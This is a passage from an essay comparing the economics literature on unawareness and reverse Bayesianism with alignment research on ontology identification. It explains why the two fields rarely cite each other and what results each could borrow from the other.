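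Schipper evidently reads more widely than that. His bibliography includes the forum post, dozens of unpublished manuscripts, and about a dozen items from AI journals and conference proceedings. One of the oldest of the AI items is a 1988 paper on awareness by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers on unawareness have therefore been in contact with AI as a field for decades, though not with the part of it concerned with goals.

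Philosophers cite alignment research when it bears on their questions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses attempts by alignment researchers to prove that artificial agents would probably seek power. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* cites MIRI's research agenda. Both papers are on the website of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where Steele and Stefánsson discussed their work in a reading group on unawareness in 2020. Steele also had funding from the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University. Steele and Stefánsson therefore probably had access to alignment research but saw no need for it in a paper about probabilities.

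### Vocabulary

None of the 250 titles in the bibliography contains the word "ontology". De Blanc writes in passing that an agent's goals may involve "anything of which the agent is aware", but he does not use "awareness" as a technical term. A search for either literature's main term would turn up little from the other.

The two literatures use different words for similar things. Karni and Vierø write that an unforeseen discovery falsifies the decision maker's "model" of the universe, but that the old model can still guide her choices in the new one. De Blanc wants the old goal to guide choices in the same way. Schipper's projection sends each state in a richer set to a state in a poorer one, and de Blanc's map φ runs in the same direction, from the new model to the old. De Blanc also borrowed the idea of bisimulation, which appears in the titles of two works on awareness in the bibliography.

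A term can also lead readers to a different literature. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis on the "ontology identification problem" has sections on reduction, multiple realizability (the idea that one property can have many different physical bases) and incommensurability (the idea that two theories may lack a common measure), which are topics a philosopher would expect under "ontology". Similarly, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein that Dale and Saad cite, uses headings such as "Realistic World-Models" and "Value Specification", which would not remind an economist of unawareness.

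The two fields' different terms probably made the overlap harder to notice, but not impossible, since Macé and colleagues used both sets of terms in one post.

### Starting points and questions

Economists and alignment researchers also mean different things by "utility function". Karni and Vierø use it to summarize a person's choices, so they can extend it once she has preferences about a new stone.

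In De Blanc's setup, a programmer writes the utility function before the agent has made any choices, so the programmer can't infer the function from them. De Blanc therefore asks what the old function implies when the agent adopts a new model of the world. That question hardly arises for an economist who can observe the person's choices again. This difference would have given each side a good reason to pass over the other's work even if they had read it.

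It also fits the references that do exist. Macé and colleagues asked what a committed agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. DiGiovanni asked how precise a person's probabilities can be, and Zhu and colleagues asked how an agent can learn about states it did not know existed. All three drew on the theory of unawareness, but none used it to reinterpret a goal. When Macé and colleagues reached the question of values, they referred readers to the alignment literature.

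This explanation is incomplete, because economists of unawareness also study values. Schipper allows a person's utilities to change with her awareness, and Karni and Vierø assign a utility to consequences she can't describe. Even an alignment researcher interested only in goals would have found relevant work in this literature.

### Why philosophers noticed

Philosophers, by comparison, took up reverse Bayesianism quickly. Wenmackers and Romeijn defended a version of it in 2016, and Bradley did so in 2017. Schipper also lists Roussos and de Canson among its defenders, and Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson among its critics.

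Philosophers of science had long asked how a Bayesian should assign a probability to a theory that nobody had thought of before. Steele and Stefánsson trace one answer, the catch-all, to Abner Shimony in 1970, and they cite a 1995 paper by Patrick Maher called "Probabilities for new theories". When economists derived a rule for new possibilities from choices, philosophers could recognize it as a proposal about their own problem. De Blanc's readers had no such reason to notice the rule, because keeping the odds of jade to plain stone at three to two does not determine what "jade" means in a new model.

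The two groups also had people in common. The economics index RePEc lists a 2016 paper by Dietrich, List and Bradley as citing *Interactive Unawareness* by Heifetz and colleagues. Steele and Stefánsson thank Vierø for discussing their paper with them, and Macé and colleagues thank Schipper. In both cases, personal contact accompanied the exchange of ideas. The contact may have led to the exchange, but people also seek out experts once they know they share a question, and a few acknowledgements aren't enough to show which came first.

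### Does the gap matter?

The lack of citation has arguably done little harm, because neither literature had a solution to the other's hardest problem. Karni and Vierø's theory relies on later choices to value a new outcome, and an agent with a hand-written goal can't supply those choices. De Blanc's method can't value a new outcome above every old one.

Reading the other field's work would also take time. Schipper's bibliography covers auction bidding, financial fraud and divorce, and only a small part of it concerns how utilities change. Poor citation also occurs within alignment research. Arbital's article on ontology identification omits de Blanc's formula, although both came from the circle around MIRI.

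Still, each side has at least one result that the other could use. De Blanc's plan to translate a utility function into many models in advance does not specify when the agent should move from one model to another. In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for such changes, which Schipper describes and extends. Ortoleva's agent, like the one in Schipper's note, acts on whichever of several priors it trusts most. When an event occurs, the agent checks how probable that prior made it. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, the agent updates in the ordinary way. If not, it drops that prior, revises its confidence in all the priors in light of the event, and adopts whichever now ranks highest.

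Suppose de Blanc's temperature agent has confidence 0.9 in a classical model and 0.1 in a quantum one, with a threshold of 0.05. It then sees a reading that has probability 0.01 under the classical model and 0.5 under the quantum one. The reading falls below the threshold, so the agent reconsiders. Its new confidence in the quantum model is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059,

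or about 0.85, and it switches. This gives the agent a definite moment at which to translate its goal or ask its designers for help, as Armstrong wants.

Ortoleva's rule requires the agent to have the quantum model on its list from the start. In Schipper's extension, a new idea alone can change the agent's prior, regardless of the threshold. Schipper also notes that choosing a single most probable prior resembles statistical hypothesis testing, so alignment researchers could have arrived at something similar without reading economics.

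The useful result for economists is Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents. Schipper needs a projection from the richer set of states to the poorer one to define what it means for the old probability ratios to be preserved. The theorem gives conditions under which any adequate new model must have such a projection for a particular concept, as with "jade" in the example of the two chips. An economist could use these conditions to judge which categories of goods will remain valid after a discovery, and so where reverse Bayesianism can apply.

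The larger missed opportunity may be experimental. De Blanc wanted to know how people reinterpret their values, and economists already run experiments on closely related questions. By Schipper's account, participants in his and Ma's test of risk preferences learned only that some lotteries had additional outcomes. An experiment could instead split a familiar prize in two, as Damour split jade. Participants would choose between a sure payment and a box that might hold the prize, learn that the prize came in two kinds, and choose again for boxes with different mixtures of the two. Their choices would show whether they treated the old value as an average, applied it to both kinds, or decided that they had only ever wanted one. Becker and colleagues' hidden urn shows how to create the surprise without lying to participants.
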